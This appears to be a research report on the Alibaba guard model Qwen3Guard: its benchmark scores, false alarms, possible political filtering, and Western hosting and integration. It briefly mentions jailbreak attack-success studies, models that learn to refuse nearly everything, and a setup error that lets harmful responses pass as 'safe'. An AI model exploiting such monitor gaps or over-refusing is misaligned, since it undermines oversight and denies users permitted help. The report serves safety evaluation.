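*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, also found that Qwen3Guard had a high rate of false alarms. It compares its authors' own guards with Qwen3Guard and two American guards. Qwen3Guard-4B detected harm best, but it led the authors' 4B guard by at most one F1 point on any of four averages. In one test for false alarms, the authors' guard flagged 9.8% of the harmless items and Qwen3Guard-4B flagged between about 20% and 29%. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8%, but its F1 scores in English were 13 to 15 points lower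 than those of the authors' guard. The authors have an interest in making their own guard look good, but the gap between this result and the 7% to 9% in the two American tests suggests that Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate depends heavily on what the harmless text looks like.

### When a baseline is not a fresh test

Papers that introduce a new guard now often use Qwen3Guard as a baseline. For example, *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard built on a small model from the French company Mistral and compares it with ten others, including Qwen3Guard.

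Outside papers that report scores for Qwen3Guard don't always add new evidence about its quality. *OpenGuardrails*, by a guard developer and a co-author at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, follows the test procedure of Qwen3Guard's makers so that the results are comparable. Its scores for Qwen3Guard-8B on six English prompt benchmarks, in both modes, match the makers' own scores to the last decimal, as do its scores for PolyGuard. The team may have rerun the tests and got exactly the same numbers, but it more likely copied them, which is a normal way to fill in a comparison table and saves computing time. The table is therefore probably not a second measurement of Qwen3Guard.

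### From baseline to judge

Abdelnasser and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's strict mode as the safety judge for their main analyses because Qwen3Guard had agreed best with their human labels. Using a guard this way requires more trust than testing it, since its mistakes carry over into the study's results.

The researchers also used Qwen3Guard for two smaller tasks. It detected refusals, matching human labels only 72.6% of the time, and it assigned provisional categories to one set of harmful prompts before people reviewed them. The reviewers moved the prompts it had labeled "politically sensitive topics" to defamation, which they found was the right category in the scheme they were using.

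*SalamahBench* is only partly a Western project. Two of its five authors work at Western universities, George Mason University in the United States and Queen's University Belfast in Britain. The lead author and one other work at a company in Cairo, and the fifth is at a Saudi university.

Three other papers from 2026 rely on Qwen3Guard, but their authors' affiliations are unconfirmed, so they can't count as Western uptake:

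- *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) uses the 8B model to judge the general safety of medical AI models that work with both images and text. Its description of the guard follows the makers' own claims about training data and benchmark results.
- *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 as its main judge and Qwen3Guard as a check. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the share of successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 2% to 19% when the authors applied their method. Llama Guard 3 had shown a similar pattern, so the finding didn't depend on one judge.
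- *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard to supply rewards during training.

The reward scheme in the last of these addresses a problem Qwen3Guard's makers had run into, where a model rewarded only for safety learns to refuse nearly everything. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns up to 1.5 points. For a merely sensitive prompt, a safe response earns up to 0.5, plus another 1.0 if it is helpful. A needless refusal therefore earns at most a third of what a safe and helpful answer does.

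Researchers can also use a general Chinese chat model as a judge instead of a guard model, giving it a written definition of harm worded to suit their study. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) instructs DeepSeek-V3.2 to decide whether a response "materially helps" with a harmful request. One of its authors then labelled 624 responses without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed on 98.6% of them. This is a better result than Qwen3Guard's in any of the independent tests above, but the material was different and possibly easier.

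Switzerland's Apertus project, which trains an open language model on a public supercomputer, also chose a general Chinese model to label a large set of training examples for safety-related filtering, including for ideologically sensitive content. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the project tried several classifiers on volunteer-labelled samples and picked one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Although the classifier wasn't Qwen3Guard, a Western public project chose a Qwen model, after a test, for a task where distrust of Chinese software might have been expected to matter most.

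### Studies that use only Western judges

Other studies leave out Chinese guards. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), from the University of Ottawa in Canada, examined whether language models become less safe when they can look things up in a collection of documents. It used three American guard models as judges, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma-2B and WildGuard, and counted a response as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The only reason the paper gives for choosing these three is that they are commonly used safety classifiers.

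Their judges often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but below 0.5 between ShieldGemma and each of the other judges. WildGuard flagged 16% of the responses about fraud and 23% of those about financial crime, while ShieldGemma flagged less than 1% of either. The overall trends were still similar whichever judge the researchers used.

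Qwen3Guard-8B scored 83.6 on the final responses in Wu and colleagues' test, while the three judges used in Ottawa scored between 50 and 70, so quality doesn't explain why Qwen3Guard wasn't used in Ottawa. Combining judges by majority vote doesn't necessarily help, because two weak judges can outvote a good one. When Abdelnasser and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard with Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard in a two-out-of-three vote, agreement with the human labels fell from 84.7% to 67.8%.

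There is no sign of distrust in the Ottawa paper either. It measured the safety of five models, including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, so the researchers were willing to run Chinese software, though studying a model requires less trust than letting one score the results. Familiarity is the likelier reason for the choice of judge. Researchers don't have to justify a judge that many earlier papers have used, but a newer one requires at least a paragraph of justification for reviewers and perhaps a validation study.

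Some benchmarks come with their own judge, so researchers don't have to choose one. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) notes that HarmBench, a 2024 American benchmark of harmful requests, provides a version of Meta's Llama-2-13B trained as a judge. StrongREJECT, also from 2024, has a judge built on Google's Gemma-2B. Seven months after Qwen3Guard's release, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) still used the StrongREJECT judge with the original paper's instructions. Both benchmarks are older than Qwen3Guard, so their defaults can't reflect a decision against it. Two examples are also too few to generalize to all Western test suites, some of which may let users choose the judge.

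### Why old judges stay in place

The plain explanation for keeping an old judge is that a new one breaks comparison with earlier scores. *SalamahBench* shows how badly. Its authors had each guard score the same 49,620 responses from each of three Arabic models. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge called unsafe:

| Judge | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 | ALLaM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 9.2 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
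| Qwen3Guard, loose | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| PolyGuard | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Karnak 1 looks like the least safe of the three models according to Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, and the safest according to PolyGuard. PolyGuard's ranking deserves little weight, since it caught only 6.7% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 give the same order but very different percentages of unsafe responses. For example, if an earlier paper found 9% of a model's responses unsafe using Llama Guard 4, and a new paper found 15% for a different model using strict Qwen3Guard, the new model could well be the safer one. Switching Qwen3Guard from loose to strict mode at least doubles every figure, so a paper's results are hard to compare with any others if it doesn't state the mode.

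General chat models can differ even more as judges. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) used several of them to measure the success rate of one attack, and the results ranged from 6% with a Qwen model to 88% with Google's Gemma. Part of that range comes from differences in the attack itself, because each judge also guided its own run. A paper would report only one of these numbers, and readers would probably attribute it to the attack rather than the judge.

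Comparability is therefore a good reason to keep an established judge, whether the proposed replacement is Chinese or American. But researchers who have stored the models' responses can also run a second guard over them and report both scores, much as *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* did for one of its experiments. This keeps the results comparable with earlier work and shows whether the conclusion depends on the judge.

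Comparability also explains little about the choice of guard in a new benchmark such as *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which had no earlier scores of its own to match. Habit, which favours the guards that came first, is a better explanation there. Comparing Qwen3Guard's uptake with that of an American guard of similar age and quality could help show whether Chinese origin is a further obstacle. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a reasonable candidate because it scored within about four points of Qwen3Guard-8B in both Microsoft's test and Wu and colleagues'. If Western researchers adopted it as a judge much faster than Qwen3Guard, neither habit nor comparability would explain the difference.

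## Does Qwen3Guard apply Chinese political limits to foreign users?

A Western company might worry that Qwen3Guard would block a customer's question about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. Searches found no published test of the guard on such topics in English or any other Western language, so it is unclear whether this would happen to most Western users. The closest evidence is a Taiwanese study in which the guard wrongly flagged some ordinary political prompts written in Chinese.

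Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that Chinese law requires companies offering generative AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Alibaba uses Qwen3Guard's technology in its own commercial filtering service, so it has a reason to build a guard that recognises such content. Everyone who downloads the guard gets the same weights, so any political limits Alibaba trained into them would also apply to foreign users.

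### A narrow definition with a broad name

One of Qwen3Guard's harm categories is "Politically Sensitive Topics". Qwen defines it as deliberately inventing or spreading falsehoods about government actions, history or public figures that are "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive the public or harm society. By that definition, a true statement about the Tiananmen killings and an opinion on Taiwan's status are both safe. Some other guard models have much broader political categories. The one described in *SingGuard* (2026) also covers advocacy of fundamental political change, illegal protests and malicious caricatures of leaders.

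Qwen3Guard may not follow its definition of political harm, though. The instructions that the Gen version receives with each conversation list only the names of the categories, not their definitions. The model learned what to treat as political harm from its training data, and other Qwen models voted on many of the labels in that data. It also can't look anything up, so it judges what is "demonstrably untrue" from what it learned in training, which could include the official version of Chinese history.

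The policy also covers prompts more broadly than responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says the guard should identify prompts that "raise potentially harmful topics", and a question can raise a topic without claiming anything false. The report also warns that the training labels reflect the cultural assumptions of their sources, and that the guard may not account for regional laws and norms.

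*SalamahBench* provides a small piece of evidence for the published definition. Its reviewers moved the prompts the guard had labeled "political" to defamation, which, like that definition, concerns false claims about people.

### A political test set that outsiders can't inspect

Qwen measured how well the guard detects political content on PolST, a Chinese test set it compiled in-house. PolST has 1,412 prompts, 862 of them labelled harmful, and 4,038 responses, half of them labelled harmful. The table compares F1 scores on PolST with scores on WildGuardTest, a general safety benchmark the team translated into Chinese.

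| Guard model | General prompts in Chinese | PolST prompts | PolST responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 84.8 | 72.3 | 85.3 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.2 | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.3 | 19.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 65.6 | 18.9 | 22.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.0 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 50.6 | 15.3 | 21.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 49.2 | 13.0 | 17.5 |
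| NemoGuard 8B | 60.7 | 5.7 | 26.3 |

Weak Chinese doesn't explain the rivals' low scores. WildGuard is only six points behind strict Qwen3Guard on the general prompts but 71 points behind on PolST. The low scores mean these guards let nearly all of the political prompts through. Llama Guard 3's score of 19.8 means it caught roughly 12% of the harmful ones, and NemoGuard's 5.7 means it caught about 3%. Since 61% of the prompts are harmful, a guard that flagged every prompt would score 75.8, more than Qwen3Guard does in loose mode.

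The meaning of the gap depends on which prompts the Qwen team labelled harmful. If those prompts spread falsehoods, as the definition requires, Qwen3Guard detects a kind of disinformation that the other guards miss. If they include true statements that the Chinese government dislikes, the score of 88.6 shows that Qwen3Guard has learned Chinese censorship, and the guards with low scores would suit Western users better. A low score may also mean that a guard's developers never tried to catch this kind of text.

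Outsiders could settle this by reading the PolST prompts, but Qwen doesn't appear to have released them. The technical report links to public copies of two other test sets the team made, but not to PolST.

The F1 score also doesn't show how often Qwen3Guard flags harmless political text, which is what a foreign user most needs to know. With strict mode's score of 88.6, the false-positive rate on these prompts could be anywhere from zero to about 40%. Strict mode would get that score if it caught all 862 harmful prompts but also flagged about 222 of the 550 harmless ones, or if it flagged no harmless prompts but missed about a fifth of the harmful ones.

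### False alarms on Taiwanese prompts

The best evidence on harmless political text comes from Chu, Wang and Huang's *TWGuard* (2026). They work at the laboratories of the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, so this isn't Western evidence. They took prompts from conversations with an experimental Taiwanese chatbot and from post titles on a popular discussion board. Software picked out the items most likely to be harmful, and at least two people labelled each one. The labellers separated prompts that a system should block from sensitive ones that a chatbot could answer carefully. This standard lets most political discussion through.

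The test set had 665 prompts, 532 of them safe. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard-8B wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts, a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The researchers read all 21 and found that 18 were about politics, many of them general discussion of public figures.

In the main example, a user asks the chatbot to play Taiwan's president, then Tsai Ing-wen, and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and its implications for Taiwan. Beijing doesn't recognise that office, so a guard with Chinese political limits might well flag the request. But the prompt also asks for an invented statement by a real politician, which a guard could classify as false information about a public figure. Testing the same request with the president of France would help separate the two explanations.

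Most of these false alarms were probably mild. Chu and colleagues found that strict mode had about three times the false-positive rate of loose mode, so loose mode must have flagged only about seven safe prompts. The other 14 or so were labelled "controversial", and at least 11 of those must have been political. That label is defensible for a guard with users in both Beijing and Taipei, but a Taiwanese company using strict mode would still block the prompts.

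Chu and colleagues were presenting a rival guard, TWGuard, which they made by training Llama Guard 3 further on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts. TWGuard wrongly flagged about one of the 532 safe prompts, or 0.2%. It had a large advantage because its training and test prompts came from the same collection and followed the same labelling rules. But the researchers deliberately used naturally occurring text instead of writing test prompts about national identity or religion, and they didn't pick prompts to make Qwen3Guard fail.

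Non-Chinese guard models also raise false alarms on Taiwanese text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard had a false-positive rate of 7.0%, nearly twice Qwen3Guard's, although the researchers didn't sort its errors by topic. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 14 safe prompts but missed 58 of the 133 unsafe ones.

Chu and colleagues also don't give the number of political prompts among the 532 safe ones. Qwen3Guard flagged nearly half of them if there were 40, but 6% if there were 300. The study shows that politics causes most of Qwen3Guard's false alarms in this setting, but not how likely Qwen3Guard is to flag a safe political prompt.

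### What the English evidence covers

The closest study in English is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and guard models by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues at universities in Turin, Copenhagen and Hamburg. It examines whether such systems remove too much text about marginalised groups. The researchers ran Qwen3Guard-8B (in strict mode), Llama Guard 3 and a research guard called MD-Judge on sentences from English web pages.

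Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and MD-Judge each judged 257,210 sentences that four older filters had all passed. "Politically Sensitive Topics" made up 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts, just behind non-violent illegal acts at 24.0%. Neither of the other two guards had a political category in its top three. Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts were mostly about intellectual property and privacy, and MD-Judge's about toxicity and how groups are represented.

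So Qwen3Guard does apply its political label to English text, but rarely. Each guard gave between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe verdicts on this set, which puts the number of sentences Qwen3Guard labeled political between about 900 and 2,500, less than 1% of the total. The paper doesn't break these sentences down by subject, so they could be about American elections, vaccine conspiracies or Xinjiang. Stranisci and colleagues have published their data and code, so another researcher could probably find out.

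All three guards flagged one of the political sentences quoted in the paper, which accused the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners to gain voters. The two students who labelled a sample for the study kept 54 sentences because removing them would have excluded a political viewpoint. At least one American guard therefore also has the problem of blocking partisan opinion in English.

Among sentences in the audit that at least one older filter had flagged, Qwen3Guard flagged 82.7% of those mentioning East Asia, while Llama Guard flagged 51.8%. A simple list of sexual words flagged 82.2% of the same group, so many of these sentences were probably sexual rather than political, and Qwen3Guard's higher rate is probably not evidence of Chinese political limits.

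Another European researcher, Gudiño-Rosero (2026), ran the 8B Stream version of Qwen3Guard on opinions that people in the United Kingdom had written about policy questions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, the resulting doctoral thesis from Toulouse, studies attempts to manipulate an AI system that summarises such opinions, so it counts only how often the guard returned the label "jailbreak". A count of the political label would have shown how the guard treats ordinary British political argument.

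### What Chinese chat models suggest

Research on general chat models gives some reason to expect that Qwen3Guard treats requests about China differently. Liu and colleagues gave ten models from China, the United States and elsewhere the same political requests, changing only whether the setting was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China, and the gap appeared even among open-weight models. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to help organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government.

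Qwen3Guard could have inherited the same behavior, since it was built from a Qwen chat model and trained using labels from Qwen models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan's sovereignty, describes censorship in DeepSeek's R1 that persists across languages and carries over to models trained on R1's output. But refusing to write something and labelling it unsafe are different tasks, so a chat model may decline to discuss Tiananmen and still correctly classify a question about it as harmless. These studies are a good reason to test Qwen3Guard, but they don't show how it classifies political questions.

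### What a company can do about it

The simplest remedy is to ignore the "Politically Sensitive Topics" category. Gen returns the safety label and the category on separate lines, so a company's software can let a text through when that is the only category listed. The company then loses whatever protection the guard offers against political disinformation. The fix also fails if the guard assigns a political text to another category, which could easily happen. "Unethical Acts", for example, includes defamation, insults and extremism, so the guard could classify harsh criticism of a leader that way.

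Loose mode would have removed about two-thirds of the false alarms in the Taiwanese test, but it doesn't switch off the political category. Loose mode's score of 72.3 on PolST means that Qwen3Guard labelled at least 57% of the harmful prompts "unsafe" outright. Loose mode also lets through borderline text of every other kind, including much abusive language. A company could avoid this by treating "controversial" as safe only when the category is political and keeping strict mode for everything else, though Qwen3Guard would still label some political text "unsafe".

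Retraining goes further, and the Taiwanese work suggests that it can require little hardware or data. Chu and colleagues trained TWGuard on a single graphics card, and a version trained on only 1,078 prompts reached an F1 of 95.6, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. But they started from Llama Guard, so nobody has shown that the same training would remove political limits from Qwen3Guard. Retraining also requires people to label local examples, and their own politics will influence which texts they call harmful.

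A company should probably test the guard before applying any remedy, since the problem may not exist in its language. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether chat models will help with influence campaigns, is a useful template. It includes 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. A model that rejects these claims is filtering for political sensitivity rather than falsehood.

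A tester could pair each claim about China given to Qwen3Guard with a similar one about another country, such as the Soviet army's suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956. If the model flags the Chinese claim and passes the Hungarian one, the country is the likely reason. If it flags both, it may just be sensitive to political violence. The tester should include questions as well as statements, use every language the company serves, and record the category and exact label each time.

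If the guard passes all 50 claims, the test rules out a high rate of false alarms, but the true rate on similar text could still be as high as about 6%. The result also covers only the topics the tester included, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever Alibaba releases a new version.

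## Which Western companies and software projects offer or run Qwen3Guard?

Companies can download Qwen3Guard and run it on their own machines or send text to a host that runs it, and Western firms and software projects support both options. The best-documented case is OVHcloud, a French cloud company that runs open models for its customers. It offers the 0.6B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard-Gen, the variant that reads a finished text and writes a verdict.

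### A French host that tested it first

OVHcloud says in its customer guide *Safety first* that it tested guard models extensively and found Qwen3Guard "the most effective". It doesn't name the other candidates or the test set. The 0.6B and 8B models both missed 20% of the harmful texts, and they wrongly flagged 6% and 4% of the harmless ones, respectively.

If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, the smaller model would wrongly flag about 594 harmless ones, and the larger model about 396. OVHcloud recommends the 8B model for subtler content such as jailbreaks, but the equal miss rates don't support this advice, though results for each type of content might.

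OVHcloud recommends Qwen3Guard but warns customers that a Chinese company's idea of toxic content may differ from theirs, and suggests ignoring any categories that don't suit them. It also describes American models as highly sensitive to hate speech and political content.

OVHcloud listed the 8B model on 22 January 2026, according to AI Model Intelligence, a site that compares model hosts, and still had it in its catalogue on 2 December 2026. The guide describes the service as a free beta, so some customers may only be trying it out.

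### Other hosts

Gcore, a cloud company based in Luxembourg, sells private copies of the 8B model at a fixed monthly price. Its marketing page, *Deploy Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B for advanced AI safety moderation*, suggests using the model for social networks, workplace chat, schools and online games. The page repeats Qwen's claims about accuracy and languages and adds no test results.

Gcore also tells customers they can set "custom thresholds", but without extra work they can choose only how to treat "controversial" text and which categories to ignore.

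Two smaller hosts also list the 8B model. FriendliAI, which began in South Korea and is now based in California, mostly reproduces Qwen's description. Featherless, which appears to be American, marks the model as "warm", meaning loaded and ready to answer, in *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* (2025). It runs a compressed version that stores each of the model's numbers in eight bits. Compression saves memory but can change some borderline verdicts, so published scores may not apply exactly.

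Cortecs, an Austrian company, may be a fifth host. AI Model Intelligence's entry *qwen3guard-gen-8b* dates the Cortecs listing to 4 February 2026, but it wrongly describes the model as a possible community modification, so Cortecs would need to confirm the listing.

A host that already runs many open models can add another at little cost, so a listing alone is weak evidence of demand. OVHcloud's offer is stronger evidence of interest than the others because the company tested Qwen3Guard and wrote a guide to it.

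### Turning three labels into pass or fail

Developers who prefer to run the guard themselves can use vLLM, a popular free program for running language models that began at the University of California, Berkeley. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* gives the commands for running all three Gen sizes on Nvidia or AMD chips. The 8B version fits on a single graphics processor. The guard accepts text in the same format as OpenAI's models, so developers can add it to an existing chatbot with few code changes.

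Mozilla.ai, an American company, supports Qwen3Guard in any-guardrail, a code library that gives different guard models a common interface. The library converts Qwen3Guard's label into a pass or fail result that a chatbot's software can act on, and also returns a risk score of 0 for "safe", 0.5 for "controversial" and 1 for "unsafe". Because the score only restates the label, it can't separate a mildly controversial text from a nearly unsafe one.

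By default, Mozilla.ai passes only text labelled "safe". API7, which makes software that sits between applications and language models, chose the opposite treatment of the middle label. The sample script in API7's *Qwen3Guard Guardrails* blocks only text labelled "unsafe". (API7's home country is unconfirmed, so its guide doesn't count as Western uptake.)

| Qwen3Guard's label | Mozilla.ai, default | Mozilla.ai, strict setting off | API7's sample script |
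|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Controversial | Block | Pass | Pass |
| Unsafe | Block | Block | Block |

Two companies could therefore install the same model with default settings and block different messages. In the Taiwanese test, the choice of setting made the difference between 21 false alarms and about seven. API7 advises developers to leave "controversial" text unblocked at first and to run the guard in a monitoring mode, which records what it would have blocked. Both companies' software blocks text by default if it can't read the guard's verdict.

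### What Mozilla.ai measured

Mozilla.ai also ran its own tests through the library. Qwen3Guard's F1 was 79.8 on OpenAI's moderation set, 86.3 on Aegis, 96.9 on WildGuardMix and 76.0 on JailbreakBench. The guard wrongly flagged 12.8% of XSTest and 81.4% of OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The OR-Bench figure is much worse than any other false-positive rate reported for Qwen3Guard. OR-Bench's prompts are worded to provoke needless refusals, and the library's default setting counts every "controversial" verdict as a failure, which probably explains part of the result. Ordinary customers rarely write such prompts, so a company shouldn't expect to block four-fifths of its harmless traffic. But a service for security researchers, crime novelists or nurses might receive many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

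Mozilla.ai doesn't specify which model size or dataset versions it used. It probably used the 0.6B model, which is the library's default. The WildGuardMix score is about eight points higher than Qwen's own best result for the 8B model on WildGuardTest, the test portion of that dataset. A smaller model probably didn't beat the 8B model by that much, so Mozilla.ai may have used a different selection of prompts. Its scores are useful as a warning about false alarms, but not for ranking Qwen3Guard against guards that other people tested.

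### A setup error that hides itself

API7's engineers describe an easy mistake that stops Gen from checking responses. A template formats the conversation for the model and, depending on the last message, requests a verdict on either a prompt or a response. The template starts the conversation at the first user message or system instruction. If a developer submits only the chatbot's response, the template drops it, and the guard returns "safe" whatever the response contained.

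A developer might not notice the error, because the guard would still run on every response and return readable verdicts. API7's script avoids the error by placing a dummy user message before the response. OVHcloud's sample code also avoids it, by submitting the text as a user's message, but the guard then evaluates any response sent this way as a prompt and doesn't report whether the chatbot refused.

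This matters for OVHcloud's customers because the company, which says guards work better on short texts, advises them to submit each part of a dialogue separately. Splitting a dialogue also removes context. "Yes, twice that amount should be enough" could be about flour or poison, and the guard can't distinguish the two without the question. Before going live, developers can detect the template error by submitting a response they know is harmful.

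### Weak support for the streaming version

OVHcloud, Gcore, FriendliAI and Featherless offer Qwen3Guard's Gen variant, and vLLM's instructions cover only Gen, although Qwen recommends the other variant, Stream, for live conversations. In March 2026, a user's thread titled "vLLM support" was open on the Hugging Face page for the 0.6B version of Stream.

Mozilla.ai supports Stream, but only for checking finished responses, so it loses Stream's main advantage, which is stopping a chatbot partway through a harmful response. The function in *Qwen3Guard-Stream* feeds the finished response to the guard token by token and returns one overall verdict. It can also mark which passages the guard flagged, which helps a person reviewing the text. Mozilla.ai has recorded no test results for Stream, and its wrapper needs an older version of a common software library.

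API7 rules out Stream for its own product because Stream has no interface for ordinary chat requests and takes token IDs instead of text. API7 instead uses Gen to check a response in overlapping chunks, and releases each chunk to the user once it passes. Each chunk is checked without the rest of the response, and a long response requires several checks. Developers can also check the whole response once before releasing it, but then the user has to wait.

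Western companies can therefore get the variant meant for labelling datasets much more easily than the one meant for live chat. Gen still works in a chatbot, particularly for checking prompts, but a company that chose Qwen3Guard for streaming would have to do much of the integration work itself.

### What the download figures show

Qwen's page for the 0.6B Gen model showed 1,334,225 downloads in the month before 11 June 2026. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* had 76,428 in the month before 2 May, about one-seventeenth as many. It would be easy to conclude that the Chinese guard had overtaken the American one, but the models' sizes are a better explanation:

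| Guard or classifier | Maker | Parameters (billions) | Downloads | Date of count (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Meta | 0.3 | 4,494,080 | 9 September |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | Alibaba | 0.6 | 1,334,225 | 11 June |
| Nemotron guard | Nvidia | 8 | About 79,000 | 15 May |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | 76,428 | 2 May |

The two small models have millions of downloads, and the two large ones have tens of thousands. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a small American safety tool, has more downloads than Qwen3Guard, though it isn't a direct competitor because it is a classifier for jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Meta requires people to apply for access to both of its models in the table, so that requirement alone can't explain Llama Guard 4's low download count.

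Automated tests can inflate a small model's download count. Mozilla.ai's library loads the 0.6B Qwen3Guard unless a developer chooses another size, so such tests are likely to use that version. A fairer comparison with Llama Guard 4 would use downloads of the 8B Qwen3Guard over the same month.

Some users may also choose the 0.6B model because the larger ones offer little extra accuracy for their purposes. API7 notes that the three Gen sizes scored 83.6, 84.0 and 84.0 on Qwen's own set of reasoning text. It suggests starting with the smallest and moving up only if tests on the company's own traffic justify the cost. OVHcloud similarly found that the 0.6B and 8B models missed the same share of harmful texts, although Qwen's broader tests show larger gaps, especially between languages.

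PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B* gives a higher download count for the same model, 3.1 million at the end of June 2026. PromptLayer, a New York company that makes tools for managing prompts, describes this as the total since release. If so, the month to 11 June accounted for over 40% of all downloads in the model's first nine months. But Hugging Face's standard data feed gives a 30-day count, and PromptLayer may have mislabelled that number. In that case, the 30-day count more than doubled in under three weeks.

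The same uncertainty applies to the table's Nemotron figure, which also comes from PromptLayer. Neither number is reliable enough to measure growth.

PromptLayer's page also shows only 73 likes for Qwen3Guard 0.6B. Most users never click the like button, but so few likes alongside more than a million monthly downloads suggest that automated requests make up much of the download count.

### What the large American platforms offer

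Many companies take their guard model from the platform that already runs their other software. Cloudflare offers Meta's older guard, *llama-guard-3-8b*, for $0.484 per million input tokens. Checking a million prompts of 500 tokens each, including instructions, would cost about $242, plus a small charge for the verdicts. The customer doesn't have to set up or maintain a server.

Nvidia's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* documents the newer Llama Guard in Nvidia's catalogue of hosted models. Nvidia also promotes its Nemotron guard, which it describes as ready for commercial use. It works with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's free library for adding safety checks to chatbots and AI agents. A developer who follows Nvidia's instructions can therefore get the chatbot software, the safety library and the guard from Nvidia.

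These pages show that Cloudflare and Nvidia offer American guards, but they don't rule out that the companies also offer Qwen3Guard. Its status is also unconfirmed at Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Red Hat and ROOST, a community that develops open safety tools. If a cloud company's catalogue doesn't include Qwen3Guard, customers can still rent a server from the company and run the guard there with vLLM, though this is less convenient.

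A company that uses the guard in its platform's catalogue may give up some accuracy for convenience. In Young's test, Llama Guard 3 caught far fewer harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it also raised fewer false alarms, so a company that mainly wants to avoid annoying customers might still prefer it. A company that expects jailbreak attempts would have good reason to consider guards outside the catalogue.

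### How the Western alternatives compare

Meta doesn't compare Llama Guard 4 with competitors' models, arguing that they follow different safety policies and so can't be compared directly. The objection is partly valid, since a guard can lose points for allowing something its makers never meant to block. But a company choosing a guard still needs to know which one best fits its own policy, and a shared test is the simplest way to find out.

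On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English responses and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught an average of 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. These figures can't be compared with Qwen's because the test sets differ, but Llama Guard 4 scored far below Qwen3Guard when Wu and colleagues ran both on the same test.

Nvidia's Nemotron guard came much closer to Qwen3Guard in that test. Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, and Nvidia put its guard on Hugging Face that August. Qwen3Guard came out in September, so neither company could have included it in its launch comparisons.

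OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard performed about as well as Qwen3Guard in both the Microsoft researchers' test and Wu and colleagues' test. It applies a policy that the developer writes, whereas Qwen3Guard has fixed categories that users can ignore but can't redefine. For example, a bank could give OpenAI's guard a rule against unauthorised investment advice, which no Qwen3Guard category covers.

European companies also have alternatives based on European models. One is *Shieldstral*, a guard built on a Mistral model, whose developers included Qwen3Guard in their comparisons. Mistral also sells a hosted moderation service, which has a category for jailbreaks. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* recommends that customers put their moderation rules directly in their requests to its chat models, so that they need neither a separate guard model nor code to interpret its scores.

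Qwen3Guard's accuracy is a good reason for a company to switch from Llama Guard, but a much weaker reason to switch from GPT-OSS-Safeguard or Nvidia's guard. Those two score so close to Qwen3Guard that the time and money needed to switch probably matter more than a point or two of F1.

### From hosting to live use

None of these hosts or software projects names a Western customer that runs Qwen3Guard in a live product. OVHcloud comes closest, since it runs the guard on its own servers for anyone who sends a request, but offering it to customers doesn't show that OVHcloud or anyone else filters a public chatbot with it. The documented commercial deployment is still the one Qwen announced at launch, in Alibaba Cloud's own guardrail service.

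Western companies have clearly reached the first two levels of uptake, since several offer Qwen3Guard, and OVHcloud and Mozilla.ai have also tested it. Live use is plausible because a customer needs only an OVHcloud account or one graphics processor, and neither requires public disclosure. A customer might also have described its use somewhere other than a host's website. Confirming a deployment would take a public statement like HubSpot's about Purple Llama.

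## What is ShieldLM, and who has used it?

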